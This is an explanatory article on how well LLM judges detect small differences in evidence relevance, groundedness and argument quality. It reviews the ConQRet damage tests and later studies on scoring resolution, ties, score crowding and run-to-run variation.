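# Can Language-Model Judges Measure Small Differences in Evidence and Argument Quality?

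## How language models are used to score evidence and arguments

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score a text or compare two texts. Researchers and companies use LLM judges for work that human readers used to do, mostly because human reading is slow and expensive, especially when an argument is long and cites many sources. They often use these judges to assess whether a text's sources support its statements and how good its argument is.

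Two 32-sentence arguments for universal health care, written from the same ten articles, might differ in only two sentences. The articles support every sentence in the first argument, but in the second, one sentence gives a figure found in none of the articles and another reverses a finding. *ConQRet* (Dhole, Shu and Agichtein, 2024) reports an average length of 32 sentences for the human-written arguments on controversial topics that it uses to test LLM judges.

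A careful person with the articles open would prefer the clean argument without much hesitation. A language-model judge might not score it higher, because the two bad sentences make up only about 6% of the text and the rest is identical. If both arguments get the same score, anyone who relies on that score will pass on an invented statistic as readily as a real one, and training a model on such scores won't teach it to prefer the clean version.

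### Relevance, groundedness and quality

Many of the texts that judges check come from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds documents on a question and a language model writes an answer from them. In Dhole and colleagues' system, a keyword search finds web pages on a topic, and a language model reorders them by how well they support the chosen side. The top pages go into a prompt with a few example arguments, and the model writes its case with numbered citations. The search may return useless pages, or the writing model may depart from good ones, so it makes sense to score the two steps separately.

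Context relevance is how closely the supplied documents bear on the question. In a sample output from Dhole and colleagues on the health care topic, the judge gives a score of 5 to a paper on the lives that universal coverage could have saved in the pandemic. It gives a 3 to a health insurer's programme overview, commenting that the overview lacks a specific focus on universal care.

Groundedness is the degree to which those documents back the statements in the text. If the pandemic paper estimates 212,000 lives, a sentence that gives the figure as 400,000 is not grounded. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) offers a test for less obvious cases. A sentence passes if an ordinary listener would agree with it once "According to P" is added to the front, where P is the source passage. The paper's example is a Wikipedia paragraph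 that gives George Harrison's date of birth (25 February 1943) and the release date of his first solo album (November 1968). The sentence "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" passes even though the paragraph doesn't state his age, because the test allows a little arithmetic. The sentence "He was 25 years old" cannot be tested until someone specifies who "he" is and which moment the sentence refers to.

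A sentence is unsupported if the supplied documents contradict it or do not back it up. Both altered sentences in the health care argument are unsupported.

Argument quality covers an argument's logic, rhetoric and contribution to the debate, and researchers often break it into 15 dimensions. An argument can be well grounded and still be weak. For example, it might accurately report ten studies on life expectancy, then conclude that the government should pay for everyone's care without mentioning what this would cost. An opponent would easily rebut this argument, even though every sentence in it has a source.

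A sentence can be grounded in its source and still be false. Rashkin and colleagues state that their test does not judge factuality and that the quality of the source needs a separate measure. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of geographic answers written from a supplied brief, checks separately whether each claim could have come from the brief alone and whether it is correct. In one of its examples, the brief records 79 restaurants and the claim misreads it, giving a different number. In another, a neighbourhood's name is correct but missing from the brief, so a strict groundedness judge should mark it as unsupported.

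The opposite case, a claim that is grounded but false, is more worrying. *DREAM* (2026), a method for evaluating research reports, includes a test with false claims that are grounded by design because they cite matching text. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) addresses a related problem by measuring separately how much of an answer rests on credible sources. On controversial topics, the gap between groundedness and truth is hard to avoid because sources disagree, so arguments on both sides can be fully grounded.

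Evaluators measure groundedness, and not just truth, partly because it is much easier to set up. According to the table in Databricks' *Built-in LLM judges*, the judges for groundedness and for the relevance of retrieved documents need no ground truth, while the judge for correctness needs a known right answer. Most open questions have no known right answer.

### What a judge receives and returns

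*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) describes a judge as a function that takes the text, a criterion, the type of evaluation and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a result such as a score, label or ranking, often with an explanation and sometimes with suggestions for improvement. This function can be applied to the same two health care arguments in quite different ways.

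In a pointwise rating, the judge rates one text alone. The groundedness prompt in *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) is typical. It contains a question, a response, the cited background information, a short definition of groundedness and a scale on which 0 is bad, 1 is fair and 2 is good. Other prompts use scales of 1 to 5 or 0 to 10. MLflow's *RetrievalGroundedness judge*, part of a toolkit for testing AI applications, answers only "yes" or "no" and gives a rationale listing which statements are supported and which are not. Microsoft's documentation gives a nearly minimal example, in which the question asks for the capital of France, the response is "Paris", the context is "Paris is the capital of France", and the result is "yes" with a reason. The health care arguments would be scored in two separate calls, each containing only one argument, and comparing the two scores would determine whether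 the clean one wins.

A pairwise comparison puts both texts into one prompt and asks which is better. One of the prompts in *ConQRet* allows the answers "Argument 1", "Argument 2" and "Tie". With this format, the judge at least sees the two altered sentences alongside their originals. The order of the texts can affect the verdict, so *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) presents pairs in both orders in some of its tests to distinguish a preference for a text from a preference for its position. The format does not measure how good either text is, so "Argument 1" may mean that the first argument is excellent, or only that the second is worse.

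In claim-level checking, the judge or an earlier model splits the text into separate claims. The judge then checks each claim against the sources, and the score is the share of claims that the sources support. *RankJudge* (2026) prompts the judge to list every atomic factual claim, such as a number, a name or a statement of cause and effect, and mark whether each is grounded. Paraphrases and reasonable inferences count as grounded, and the list leaves out hedges and filler. In *When to Remember, When to Abstain* (2026), the judge returns the text of each assertion, a verdict and a one-sentence reason.

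If each sentence of the health care arguments held exactly one claim, a perfect checker would report 32 out of 32 for the clean argument and 30 out of 32, or 93.75%, for the one with two false claims. But real sentences can hold several claims, so *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* uses fixed rules for splitting them. It separates figures from the interpretations that rest on them and breaks lists into their items. If the 32 sentences were split finely enough to yield 80 claims, the same two false claims would leave a score of 97.5%. The measured difference between the two arguments therefore depends partly on how the text is split.

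Two rates describe how well such a checker works. The detection rate is the share of unsupported claims that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of supported claims that it flags by mistake.

### Resolution, and what it is not

The property at stake in the health care case is called resolution. JCGM's *4.14 resolution*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology, defines it as the smallest change in the measured quantity that causes a perceptible change in the reading. A bathroom scale that shows only whole kilograms, for example, will usually miss the added weight of a glass of water. For an LLM judge, resolution is the smallest true difference between two items at which the judge can reliably rank them correctly.

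"Reliably" needs a number. Usami and colleagues build sets of texts in which each text meets one more requirement than the last, so that the better text in any pair is known and so is the size of the gap. For a gap δ they record

S(δ) = the probability that the judge picks the better text when the gap is δ,

with ties counted as misses, and then report the smallest tested gap at which S(δ) reaches 0.75. The threshold is a convention, and someone with more at stake might want 0.95. For groundedness the natural unit of δ is the unsupported sentence, and the health care case asks whether the judge's resolution is two sentences or better.

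Ordering accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the better text the higher score. It depends on how much the texts in each pair differ in quality, so a figure reported without the size of those gaps means little. It also depends on how ties are counted. If a judge puts 30 of 100 pairs in the right order and 10 in the wrong order, and ties the other 60, its ordering accuracy is 30%, or 75% if ties are left out. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, also uses a version that counts each tie as half a success, because someone who has to choose between tied texts will choose at random. That version gives 60% in this example. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) treats a tie between equivalent texts as a sign that a bias did not affect the judge's scores, and a tie between texts of moderately different quality as lost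 resolution.

A judge's resolution may vary across the scale. The metrology entry notes that resolution can depend on noise and on the value of the quantity being measured. A judge might distinguish a text with no unsupported sentences from one with two, but fail to distinguish a text with ten from one with twelve, or the reverse.

Repeatability is one of two properties often reported for judges that can be mistaken for resolution. It is how close the scores are when the same judge scores the same text again. JCGM's *2.20 repeatability condition of measurement* requires the same procedure, operators, measuring system, conditions and location, which for a judge means the same model, prompt and settings. A judge that gives every argument 4 out of 5 is perfectly repeatable but has no resolution. A judge whose scores vary between 3 and 5 from run to run might still average 4.3 on the clean health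 care argument and 4.1 on the other, so that enough runs put the two in the right order even though single scores are unreliable. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, points out that repeated runs under one prompt capture only the randomness in how the model produces its output. They do not show whether rewording the instructions would change the verdict, or whether the verdict is right. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) accordingly tests consistency first and then, separately, alignment with people.

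The other is average agreement with people. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. In his worked example, two raters agree on six of ten yes-or-no items but get an alpha of only 0.095, because chance alone would have produced nearly as much agreement. Since people also disagree with each other, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) compares the alpha between the judge and human raters with the alpha among the human raters.

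High agreement is good news, but it can come from easy distinctions. Landesberg splits every score into two parts, the average for the prompt and the deviation of the particular answer from that average:

score = prompt average + deviation of this answer.

Suppose nearly all arguments are good on one topic, which has excellent sources, and nearly all are bad on another. A judge that scores arguments by their topic will agree with human raters across the whole collection, but its scores may be no better than chance at ranking two arguments on the same topic. Similarly, a judge may agree with human raters on a test set that mixes superb and terrible arguments but fail to distinguish arguments of similar quality.

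### What people use the scores for

How small a difference a judge must detect depends on how its scores are used. Comparing systems is the least demanding use. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality benchmarks, ranks language models by their average results over large sets of questions, with separate tests for recalling facts and for grounding answers in a supplied document. With thousands of answers per system, the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of their number, so a judge can be wrong about many single answers and still get the ranking right. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that when a ranking is built from pairwise verdicts, the pairs far apart in quality mostly determine it and mistakes on close pairs have little effect. However, if a judge always gives the same score to answers with no unsupported sentences and answers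 with two, averaging more scores will not reveal the difference.

Language-model judges can also check single answers. Microsoft, for example, suggests checking the groundedness of a response before returning it to the user. Errors in a single check can't be averaged out over many answers, so the judge must be able to detect small differences near the pass mark. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) uses the strictest possible mark, counting a response as accurate only if the supplied document fully supports it. A judge applying that rule as a filter would need to distinguish an answer with no unsupported sentences from an answer with one, but not an answer with ten from an answer with twelve, since both fail. For this use, Zhu recommends comparing the judge's pass-or-fail decisions with known correct ones and reporting wrongful passes and wrongful rejections separately.

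Of these uses, training a model depends most on the judge's ability to detect small differences. The model being trained, usually called the policy, writes several answers to one prompt. The judge's scores then serve as rewards, as labels for which answer is preferable, or as a way to choose examples for another model to imitate. Because all the answers come from the same policy, they tend to be similar, and they should become more so as training removes gross errors. Landesberg gives an example from the related task of picking the best of four answers, whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that ties all four leaves the choice to chance, with an expected quality of about 0.74, although the same judge may perform well on a large and varied test set. In training, such a tie means that the scores do not favor the 0.90 answer. Ranking the answers in the wrong order is worse,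 because it rewards the policy for a poorer answer. A reward also needs good resolution wherever the policy's answers fall on the quality scale, which changes as the policy learns, whereas a filter needs it only near its pass mark.

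## Tests that add off-topic documents and false sentences step by step

To measure a judge's resolution, an experimenter needs texts whose true order is certain. One way to make them is to damage a good text in measured steps. Dhole and colleagues did this in December 2024 with arguments from ProCon.org, which sets out the cases for and against controversial policies. They swapped some source documents for off-topic ones, or some sentences for false ones, and checked whether the judges' scores fell. Their main judges were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the results describe models of 2024 and not the much stronger ones in use now. The version they published at a conference in April 2025 gives the same figures.

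### The benchmark and its seven prompts

The arguments on ProCon.org cite journals, news outlets and other web pages. The researchers retrieved the text of 6,514 of the 7,177 cited sources; the rest were behind firewalls or in formats their software could not read. The benchmark covers 98 topics, 68 for training and 30 for testing, and the two groups share no documents. A test topic has 32 relevant documents on average, about 16 for each side. Most documents run from a few hundred to 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so ten of the longer ones can make a prompt as long as a novel.

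The study compares seven ways of asking for a score:

- The single-score prompt, which comes from the evaluation library TruLens, asks for one number from 0 to 10 for all the documents together.
- The checklist prompt asks for "true" or "false" on six fixed criteria, one of which is whether there is little unrelated material.
- The scripted prompt, adapted from an earlier method called G-Eval, takes the model through fixed steps and ends with one score from 1 to 5.
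- The key-point prompt has the model list 20 points that matter to the topic, then rate how well the documents cover each.
- The combined key-point prompt uses such lists to assess relevance, groundedness and which of two arguments is better, all in one reply.
- The combined rating prompt asks for the same three results in one reply, but without the lists.
- The document-by-document prompt asks for a separate relevance score for each document, then for groundedness and 15 ratings of argument quality in the same reply.

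Some smaller models, Microsoft's Phi-3 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, could not do the task because they often left out values or returned output in the wrong format.

### Replacing documents

In the main relevance test, the judge received documents that ProCon's own writers had cited, with a growing share of them replaced by random documents from other topics. GPT-4o gave these average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

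| Share of documents replaced | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | .914 | .897 | .834 | .893 | .772 | .214 |
| Checklist | .960 | .914 | .833 | .661 | .506 | .017 |
| Scripted | .869 | .821 | .773 | .698 | .621 | .295 |
| Key points | .925 | .923 | .928 | .781 | .686 | .094 |
| Combined key points | .880 | .873 | .826 | .791 | .634 | .477 |
| Combined ratings | .722 | .616 | .545 | .372 | .333 | .157 |
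| Document by document | .708 | .670 | .480 | .458 | .329 | .169 |

With the single-score prompt, a set with half its documents off-topic scored .893, almost the same as a set with a tenth off-topic and higher than a set with a fifth off-topic. With 70% of the documents replaced, the score was only .142 below the clean set's. It then dropped by .558 when the last relevant documents were replaced.

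Part of this may be due to what the prompts ask rather than to the model. The single-score prompt tells the judge to consider how much of the topic the documents cover, and five good documents may cover a topic nearly as well as ten. The key-point prompt also measures coverage, and its score hardly changes until half the documents are gone. The checklist and scripted prompts ask directly about unrelated material, and their scores fall at every step. A prompt meant to detect unrelated documents should therefore probably ask about them directly. However, coverage does not explain why the single score rises between 20% and 50%.

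Dhole and colleagues count a test as successful when the score falls at every step, which happened with five of the seven prompts. This requirement is fairly weak because a fall of any size counts. For example, when the smaller GPT-4o-mini judged documents opposing a proposal, the combined rating prompt's score fell only from .769 with 20% replaced to .767 with 50% replaced. In the GPT-4o results, the document-by-document score drops by .190 between 10% and 20% but by only .022 between 20% and 50%, although three times as many documents change.

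A prompt that worked with one model did not reliably work with another, and no prompt worked with all four models tested. Gemini 1.5 Flash's scores fell at every step with only three of the seven prompts, including the single-score prompt, which had failed with GPT-4o. Scores from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, fell at every step with two prompts, and its output was unusable with three others.

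A second version of the test used documents that the study's search system had retrieved. Here the researchers could compare the judge's results with true precision, which is the share of the documents that ProCon cites for the topic:

| Share of documents replaced | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True precision | .505 | .344 | .248 | .097 | .038 |
| Document-by-document estimate | .548 | .467 | .353 | .171 | .059 |
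| Single score | .924 | .845 | .821 | .907 | .817 |

The document-by-document estimate falls as true precision falls and is never more than .123 away from it, while the single score stays above .8 throughout. The document-by-document estimate is the best result in the study for any judge, which makes sense because deciding whether one page is about health care is much easier than summing up ten pages in one number.

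The estimate is too high at every level, but the judge may not be the only cause. A retrieved page can be useful for a topic even if ProCon cites it only under a different one, and such a page would be labeled irrelevant.

The steps also seem larger than labeled. Replacing 10% of a list can lower its precision by at most .10, but the reported precision falls by .161 at the first step. Either more than a tenth of the relevant documents were lost, or the two averages come from different lists or cut-offs. Either way, the result does not show that the judge can detect one off-topic document in ten.

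### Replacing sentences

To test groundedness, the researchers kept the documents the same and altered the argument. They gave GPT-4o an expert-written argument with its documents and told it to pick sentences that rely on the documents, such as those with figures, quotations or names. GPT-4o then rewrote each sentence to contradict both the original and its source. One original sentence criticises TikTok for promoting dangerous challenges despite at least six deaths. In the altered version, TikTok promotes safe practices and its challenges have caused no deaths.

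The damaged arguments had 5 or 20 false sentences, or about 16% and 63% of an average argument of 32 sentences. If every original sentence had support, the supported share would fall from 1 to .84 and then to .375. The paper does not name the judge model behind these average scores:

| False sentences | 0 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True supported share | 1 | .84 | .375 |
| Single score | .862 | .552 | .193 |
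| Checklist | .778 | .224 | .000 |
| Scripted | .825 | .491 | .266 |
| Key points | .914 | .682 | .210 |
| Combined key points | .899 | .627 | .212 |
| Combined ratings | .681 | .462 | .000 |
| Document by document | .979 | .938 | .729 |

Every score falls at both steps, but the amounts differ widely. The first five false sentences lower the checklist score by .554 and the document-by-document score by .041, a thirteenfold difference. The single score falls by .310, about twice the drop in the true share. A groundedness score of .73 therefore can't be read as 73% support without knowing how the prompt affects scores. Under the document-by-document prompt, .73 is the average score for arguments in which most sentences contradict their sources.

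The prompt whose scores best track the addition of off-topic documents is also the one whose scores change least when false sentences are added. This is probably because the judge scores each document separately but gives the whole argument a single groundedness rating, in the middle of a long reply that must also contain 15 other ratings. The prompt doesn't require the judge to go through the argument sentence by sentence.

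The combined key-point prompt has the judge list 20 points from the documents and rate how well the argument covers each one. An argument can therefore score well by repeating its sources, even if it also contains unsupported sentences. If a writer added an invented statistic to an argument that already covered all 20 points, the prompt would give the judge no reason to change the score.

The checklist and combined rating scores reach zero at 20 false sentences, although 12 of the 32 sentences are still true. An argument with 30 false sentences could not score any lower. That would be a problem if the scores were used as a reward, though not if they were used as a strict filter.

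Untouched arguments do not get full marks either, and their average scores range from .681 to .979. Some deductions may be fair. The researchers could not retrieve every source that ProCon cites, so some original sentences may lack support in the documents the judge received.

These figures are averages over arguments, so ordering accuracy cannot be calculated from them. If the document-by-document rating moves in steps of a fifth of the scale, an average fall of .041 could result from one argument in five losing a single step while the rest did not change. The judge would then have ordered about 20% of the pairs correctly and tied the rest. The single score's fall of .310 could mean that nearly every damaged argument lost three points out of ten, or that a third of them lost almost all their points and the others did not change. Ordering accuracy would be close to 100% in the first case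 and about 33% in the second.

### Both kinds of damage at once

The two health care arguments from the start differ by two sentences, which is less than the smallest gap in this table. Dhole and colleagues tried differences close to that size only in a final test, where they varied both kinds of damage together. They replaced 0, 10, 50 or 75% of the documents and 0, 5 or 20 sentences. The judges were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, given the document-by-document prompt because it returns all the scores at once.

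The results at these levels were good. False sentences did not affect the relevance scores, and groundedness and quality scores fell as the number of false sentences rose, whatever the share of off-topic documents. The results were worse when the researchers added arguments with 2 and 10 false sentences, which they report as plotted curves with only a short description. Relevance scores still tended to fall as off-topic documents increased, but they no longer separated the finer levels. GPT-4o seemed more reliable than Gemini on groundedness. The December 2024 version adds that quality scores fell consistently only at some levels of off-topic material.

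The paper concludes from this that language models can reliably estimate context relevance, but that judges of this kind cannot reliably evaluate groundedness or overall quality. It adds that, on all the measures, judges are "not able to distinguish reliably between finer levels" of irrelevant evidence or false content. The December 2024 version, but not the conference version, also warns about using such judges as teachers or as substitutes for human preferences.

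The same paper is much more positive about the test with 0, 5 and 20 false sentences. It calls all the metrics "effective in displaying explainable differences" and concludes that its judges align strongly with human evaluations. The praise and the criticism are consistent if the praise applies to gaps of five sentences or more and the criticism to smaller ones. But the paper's statement that judges cannot reliably evaluate groundedness is not limited to small gaps, and quoting only one of the two passages would misrepresent the study.

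A bigger problem is that the negative conclusion is worded as a finding about prompted judges in general, but the final test used the prompt whose groundedness score changes least. Five false sentences lower that score by .041, so if the effect is proportional, two would lower it by about .016, which is probably too small to see in a plot. On the same assumption, two false sentences would lower the single score by about .12 and the checklist score by about .22. The paper reports no groundedness results for those prompts with two false sentences, so it leaves open whether a better prompt would have separated the two health care arguments.

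### How much the tests can show

Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. The paper doesn't report error bars or the number of arguments behind these averages. If each average covers 60 arguments, one for each side of the 30 test topics, and individual scores have a standard deviation of .15, the difference between two independent averages would have a standard error of about .027, or somewhat less if the same arguments appear at every level. A fall of .022, like the one in the document-by-document relevance score between 20% and 50%, could easily be noise. The rise in the single score from .834 to .893 is less likely to be noise. The groundedness drops of .2 or more are too large to be explained by noise of this size, but the document-by-document prompt's drop of .041 could be.

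A fall at every step is also weaker evidence for groundedness, which has three levels, than for relevance, which has six, because three averages with no real trend would come out in the right order one time in six. Most of the groundedness drops are large enough to make up for this. But the gap between 0 and 5 false sentences is too wide to show how few a judge can detect, because a judge that notices a single false sentence and one that needs four could produce much the same table.

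The damage was also easy to detect, because a random document from another topic is obviously out of place, whereas a search system's real mistakes tend to be pages that are nearly relevant. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) had language models mark the relevant passages in Wikipedia articles that people had already marked. The models struggled when only a small passage in a long article was relevant or when the useful parts were scattered. Saha and colleagues also cite earlier work that ranked search systems using language models' relevance judgements. In one study, these rankings had a correlation of .8 or more with rankings based on human judgements. In another, the correlation was only about .51 among the 20 best systems, which are presumably the hardest to tell apart.

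Direct contradictions are also easy to detect. The instructions for writing false sentences include an example in which Mount Everest is 9,500 metres high and home to an ancient civilisation, which a judge could reject without opening a document. The TikTok example praises the platform in the middle of a case against it, so a judge might notice that the sentence doesn't fit the argument. Real unsupported sentences are usually harder to spot. For example, they may give a figure that is slightly too high or state a finding too confidently. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), seven judges responded on average to only about 32% of edits that changed a text's content.

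Because the test errors are easy to spot, success at the coarse levels is weak evidence that judges will do well on ordinary errors. Failure at the fine levels is stronger evidence that they will do poorly, since a judge and prompt that miss two blatant contradictions are unlikely to catch two subtle exaggerations. This evidence covers only one prompt and two models from 2024.

### Later tests with graded damage

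Usami and colleagues come closest to measuring resolution directly, though not for groundedness. When two of their graded texts differed by five requirements, all three small open models they tested always chose the better one. When the texts differed by one requirement, Qwen2.5-14B still chose correctly every time, Qwen2.5-32B did so 94% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B 61% of the time. By the 75% threshold, only the two Qwen models can resolve a difference of one requirement.

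The study has only ten tasks, but it includes a useful control. In some pairs, the two texts are worded differently but meet the same requirements, so the right answer is a tie. Qwen2.5-14B named a winner in 99% of these pairs, so its choice of a winner doesn't show that a difference exists. Llama chose by position in 58 of 60 such pairs, so its 61% looks little better than chance. Qwen2.5-32B named a winner in 26% of cases. A stricter prompt reduced this to zero, but it also cut the model's success on one-requirement differences from 94% to 50%, because the model called many real differences ties. Measured resolution therefore depends partly on how readily a judge declares a tie, which the wording of the prompt can change.

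*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested pointwise ratings on essays written to match each score from 1 to 6. One model wrote these essays, starting from a collection of school students' argumentative essays, and another checked that they had reached the intended level. Three of the four judges were models from 2025, and the fourth was GPT-4o. The judges gave exactly the intended score between 58% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 77% (GPT-4o) of the time. The correlations between intended and given scores, at .90 to .96, made the judges look much more accurate.

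The average errors explain how both can be true. GPT-4o missed the intended score on 22.6% of the essays and was off by .226 points on average, so each miss must have been by exactly one level. A judge like that will almost never confuse a 2 with a 5, but it will often give a 4 and a 5 the same score. The percentages fit a set of only about 31 essays, which is too few to show that GPT-4o is the better judge. A smaller model from the same family wrote the essays.

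The judges did worse on real essays. Dev and colleagues also changed the layout, wording or length of ten student essays without changing the content. The judges' scores matched the expected ones between 35% and 60% of the time on average, depending on the change. After one kind of layout change, which involved blank spaces, the average error was between 1.0 and 1.7 points, more than the gap between neighbouring levels. A one-point difference between two essays is therefore weak evidence of which is better.

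Other studies with graded damage do not answer the question. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) damages good answers at two levels of severity by cutting sentences, shuffling them, changing numbers, removing names or adding repetition. A small Qwen model compared each damaged answer with the original and chose the original in 81.5% of its non-tied verdicts in English and 66% in Swahili. But KC pools the two levels, so the results cannot show whether lighter damage is harder to detect. The test also uses only ten original answers per language, and the judge has no source documents, so it can recognise a changed number only if it learned the correct one in training.

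In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) damages the evidence given to the model that writes the answer. When misleading edits affected 40% of the targeted sentences, the English accuracy of one fact-checking model, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 80% to 22%. When they affected 70%, it fell to 17%. Scores from two judges, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1, declined more slowly than accuracy, and Shah concludes that automatic judging underestimates the harm. This doesn't quite follow, because the judges were rating how well the model used the evidence it received. A model that reasons soundly from doctored evidence should get a decent rating even when its answer is wrong. Three of the five criteria also concern bias, which the damage was unlikely to affect.

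*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) finds the same pattern as the seven ConQRet prompts, although it does not use fixed levels of damage. Three judges scored answers before and after different methods had removed or rewritten unsupported content. All three ranked the methods in the same order, but their estimates of how much the repairs helped differed by up to a factor of about nine. One judge flagged more than 94% of the answers in every condition, which left little room for its results to show an improvement.

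No one appears to have published a rerun of ConQRet's damage tests with judges from 2025 or 2026. Newer models read long documents much better than GPT-4o did, and they might well separate the two health care arguments. A study to test this would not need to be large, but it would need pairs of arguments that differ by one or two false sentences, with errors as subtle as those models make in practice. It would also need to report ordering accuracy for each prompt instead of average scores. If a judge's true ordering accuracy were 75%, about 290 pairs would measure it to within five percentage points. With 60 pairs, the margin would be eleven points.

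## Why ratings on a fixed scale hide small differences

After reading the prompt, a judge model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software produces the rating by either taking the most probable token or drawing one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a judge rates the two health care arguments from 1 to 5. For the clean argument, it gives the score 4 a probability of .60 and the score 5 a probability of .40. For the argument with two false sentences, the probabilities are .75 and .25. The model has correctly given the clean argument a higher probability of scoring 5.

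If the software takes the most probable token, both arguments get a 4 every time. If it samples from the probabilities, the clean argument scores higher in 30% of cases (.40 × .75) and lower in 15% (.60 × .25), and the remaining 55% are ties. Either way, the user sees whole numbers that carry much less information than the probabilities.

Many judges write a rationale before the score, so randomness enters earlier. A different word near the start of the rationale can change whether the model detects one of the false sentences.

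### Few score values and many ties

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, measured how often this kind of rounding hides a preference. They took 5,000 prompts from a public collection that pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. Twelve open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, three of them trained specifically as judges, rated each answer alone, 10 times on a scale of 1 to 5 and 10 times on a scale of 1 to 10. The results for three of the judges were:

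| Judge | Scale | Preferred answer higher | Tie | Preferred answer lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Llama 8B | 1–5 | 32.5% | 42.8% | 24.7% |
| Llama 8B | 1–10 | 42.6% | 22.9% | 34.5% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

On the 1–5 scale, Llama 70B gave the preferred answer a strictly higher score in only 50.1% of pairs. If ties count as correct, the figure is 92.6%. Reporting only one of these figures would make the judge look either useless or excellent. GPT-4 supplied the preferences, so some of the "wrong" orders may be disagreements between the two models.

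Lengthening the scale from 1–5 to 1–10 reduced ties from an average of 53% of pairs to 36% across the 12 judges, but the new verdicts were wrong almost as often as they were right. The share of pairs ordered correctly rose by 9.4 percentage points, and the share ordered incorrectly rose by 8.2. If each tie counts as half a success, average ordering accuracy rose only from 60.4% to 61.0%. Llama 70B gained 3.4 points, while nine of the 12 judges gained or lost less than one point.

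Thonet, Rozen and Besacier (2024), in *ELITR-Bench*, found that a language-model judge could not distinguish all the levels of a 10-point scale, even when given a description of each one. They put 130 questions about meeting transcripts to three language models. A 2023 version of GPT-4 compared each of the 390 answers with a known correct one and scored it from 1 to 10, and one of the researchers scored the same answers by hand. GPT-4's average scores formed three clusters, corresponding to the researcher's scores of 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. On average, GPT-4 therefore gave about the same score to answers that the researcher had scored 6 as to those the researcher had scored 10.

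The correlation between GPT-4's scores and the researcher's was .82, which does not reveal this problem. Average scores from 10 crowd workers rose with the researcher's scores in a much straighter line. The crowd workers had an advantage because 10 of their ratings were averaged for each answer, compared with one from GPT-4. However, GPT-4's figure for each level was also an average over many answers, so random variation is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The finding comes from one old model, one task and one expert, and other judges may well distinguish more than three levels.

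### Crowding near the top

In Girrbach and colleagues' test, preferred answers often scored above 8 out of 10, but two of the largest judges also gave rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. The researchers suggest that most answers look good when a judge rates them one at a time.

Newer judges also give many answers similar scores. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answer 2,284 prompts in mathematics, science, coding and general instructions, and then rate its own answers from 0 to 5. It gave 78.9% of them full marks. Many of those marks were probably fair, since a correct answer to a mathematics problem deserves a 5. But the average on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended prompts, was 97.4 out of 100 after rescaling, which leaves almost no room to separate a good answer from a better one.

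In *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input*, Li, Qin and Sheng (2025) tested Google's Gemini on 246 articles from three leading journals and found its grades "prone to poor discrimination". All the articles had passed demanding peer review, so they may have differed little in quality. A judge that scores a well-trained model's answers faces the same difficulty.

Crowding hides small differences when the judge also has to round its scores. If most texts fall between 4 and 5 and the judge can return only those two numbers, the five-point scale has become a two-point one. If the judge could return scores such as 4.62 and 4.58, crowding would do no harm, because anyone could stretch the scale to show the gap. A text that already has full marks also cannot score higher, however much someone improves it.

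The end points of the scale also affect the scores. When Kim and colleagues changed the range to 6.2–7.2, GPT-5-mini's most common score was 7.0, not 7.2, apparently because the model tends to give round numbers. Rescaled to 0–100, a 7.0 becomes 80, whereas the most common score on the 0–5 scale becomes 100. A pass mark chosen for one scale may therefore be wrong for another.

However, a judge's scores can shift a lot when the scale changes, even if it still usually ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Kim and colleagues also compared ratings on a 0–5 scale and a 0.74–1.48 scale. With both converted to 0–100, Gemma-3-4B's two scores differed by more than 10 points for 88% of answers, compared with 15.7% for Qwen3-8B. Yet Gemma was slightly better at scoring correct answers above wrong ones, doing so 87.5% of the time, compared with 84.1% for Qwen (counting each tie as half).

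### Variation between runs

Repeated ratings of the same answer often differ. With moderate randomness, the most consistent judges in Girrbach and colleagues' study gave an answer its most common score in 70–80% of runs. Llama 8B and Prometheus, a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a judge, did so in only 40–50%. Turning the randomness off makes the ratings more repeatable, but in the health care example the judge then gives both arguments a 4 every time.

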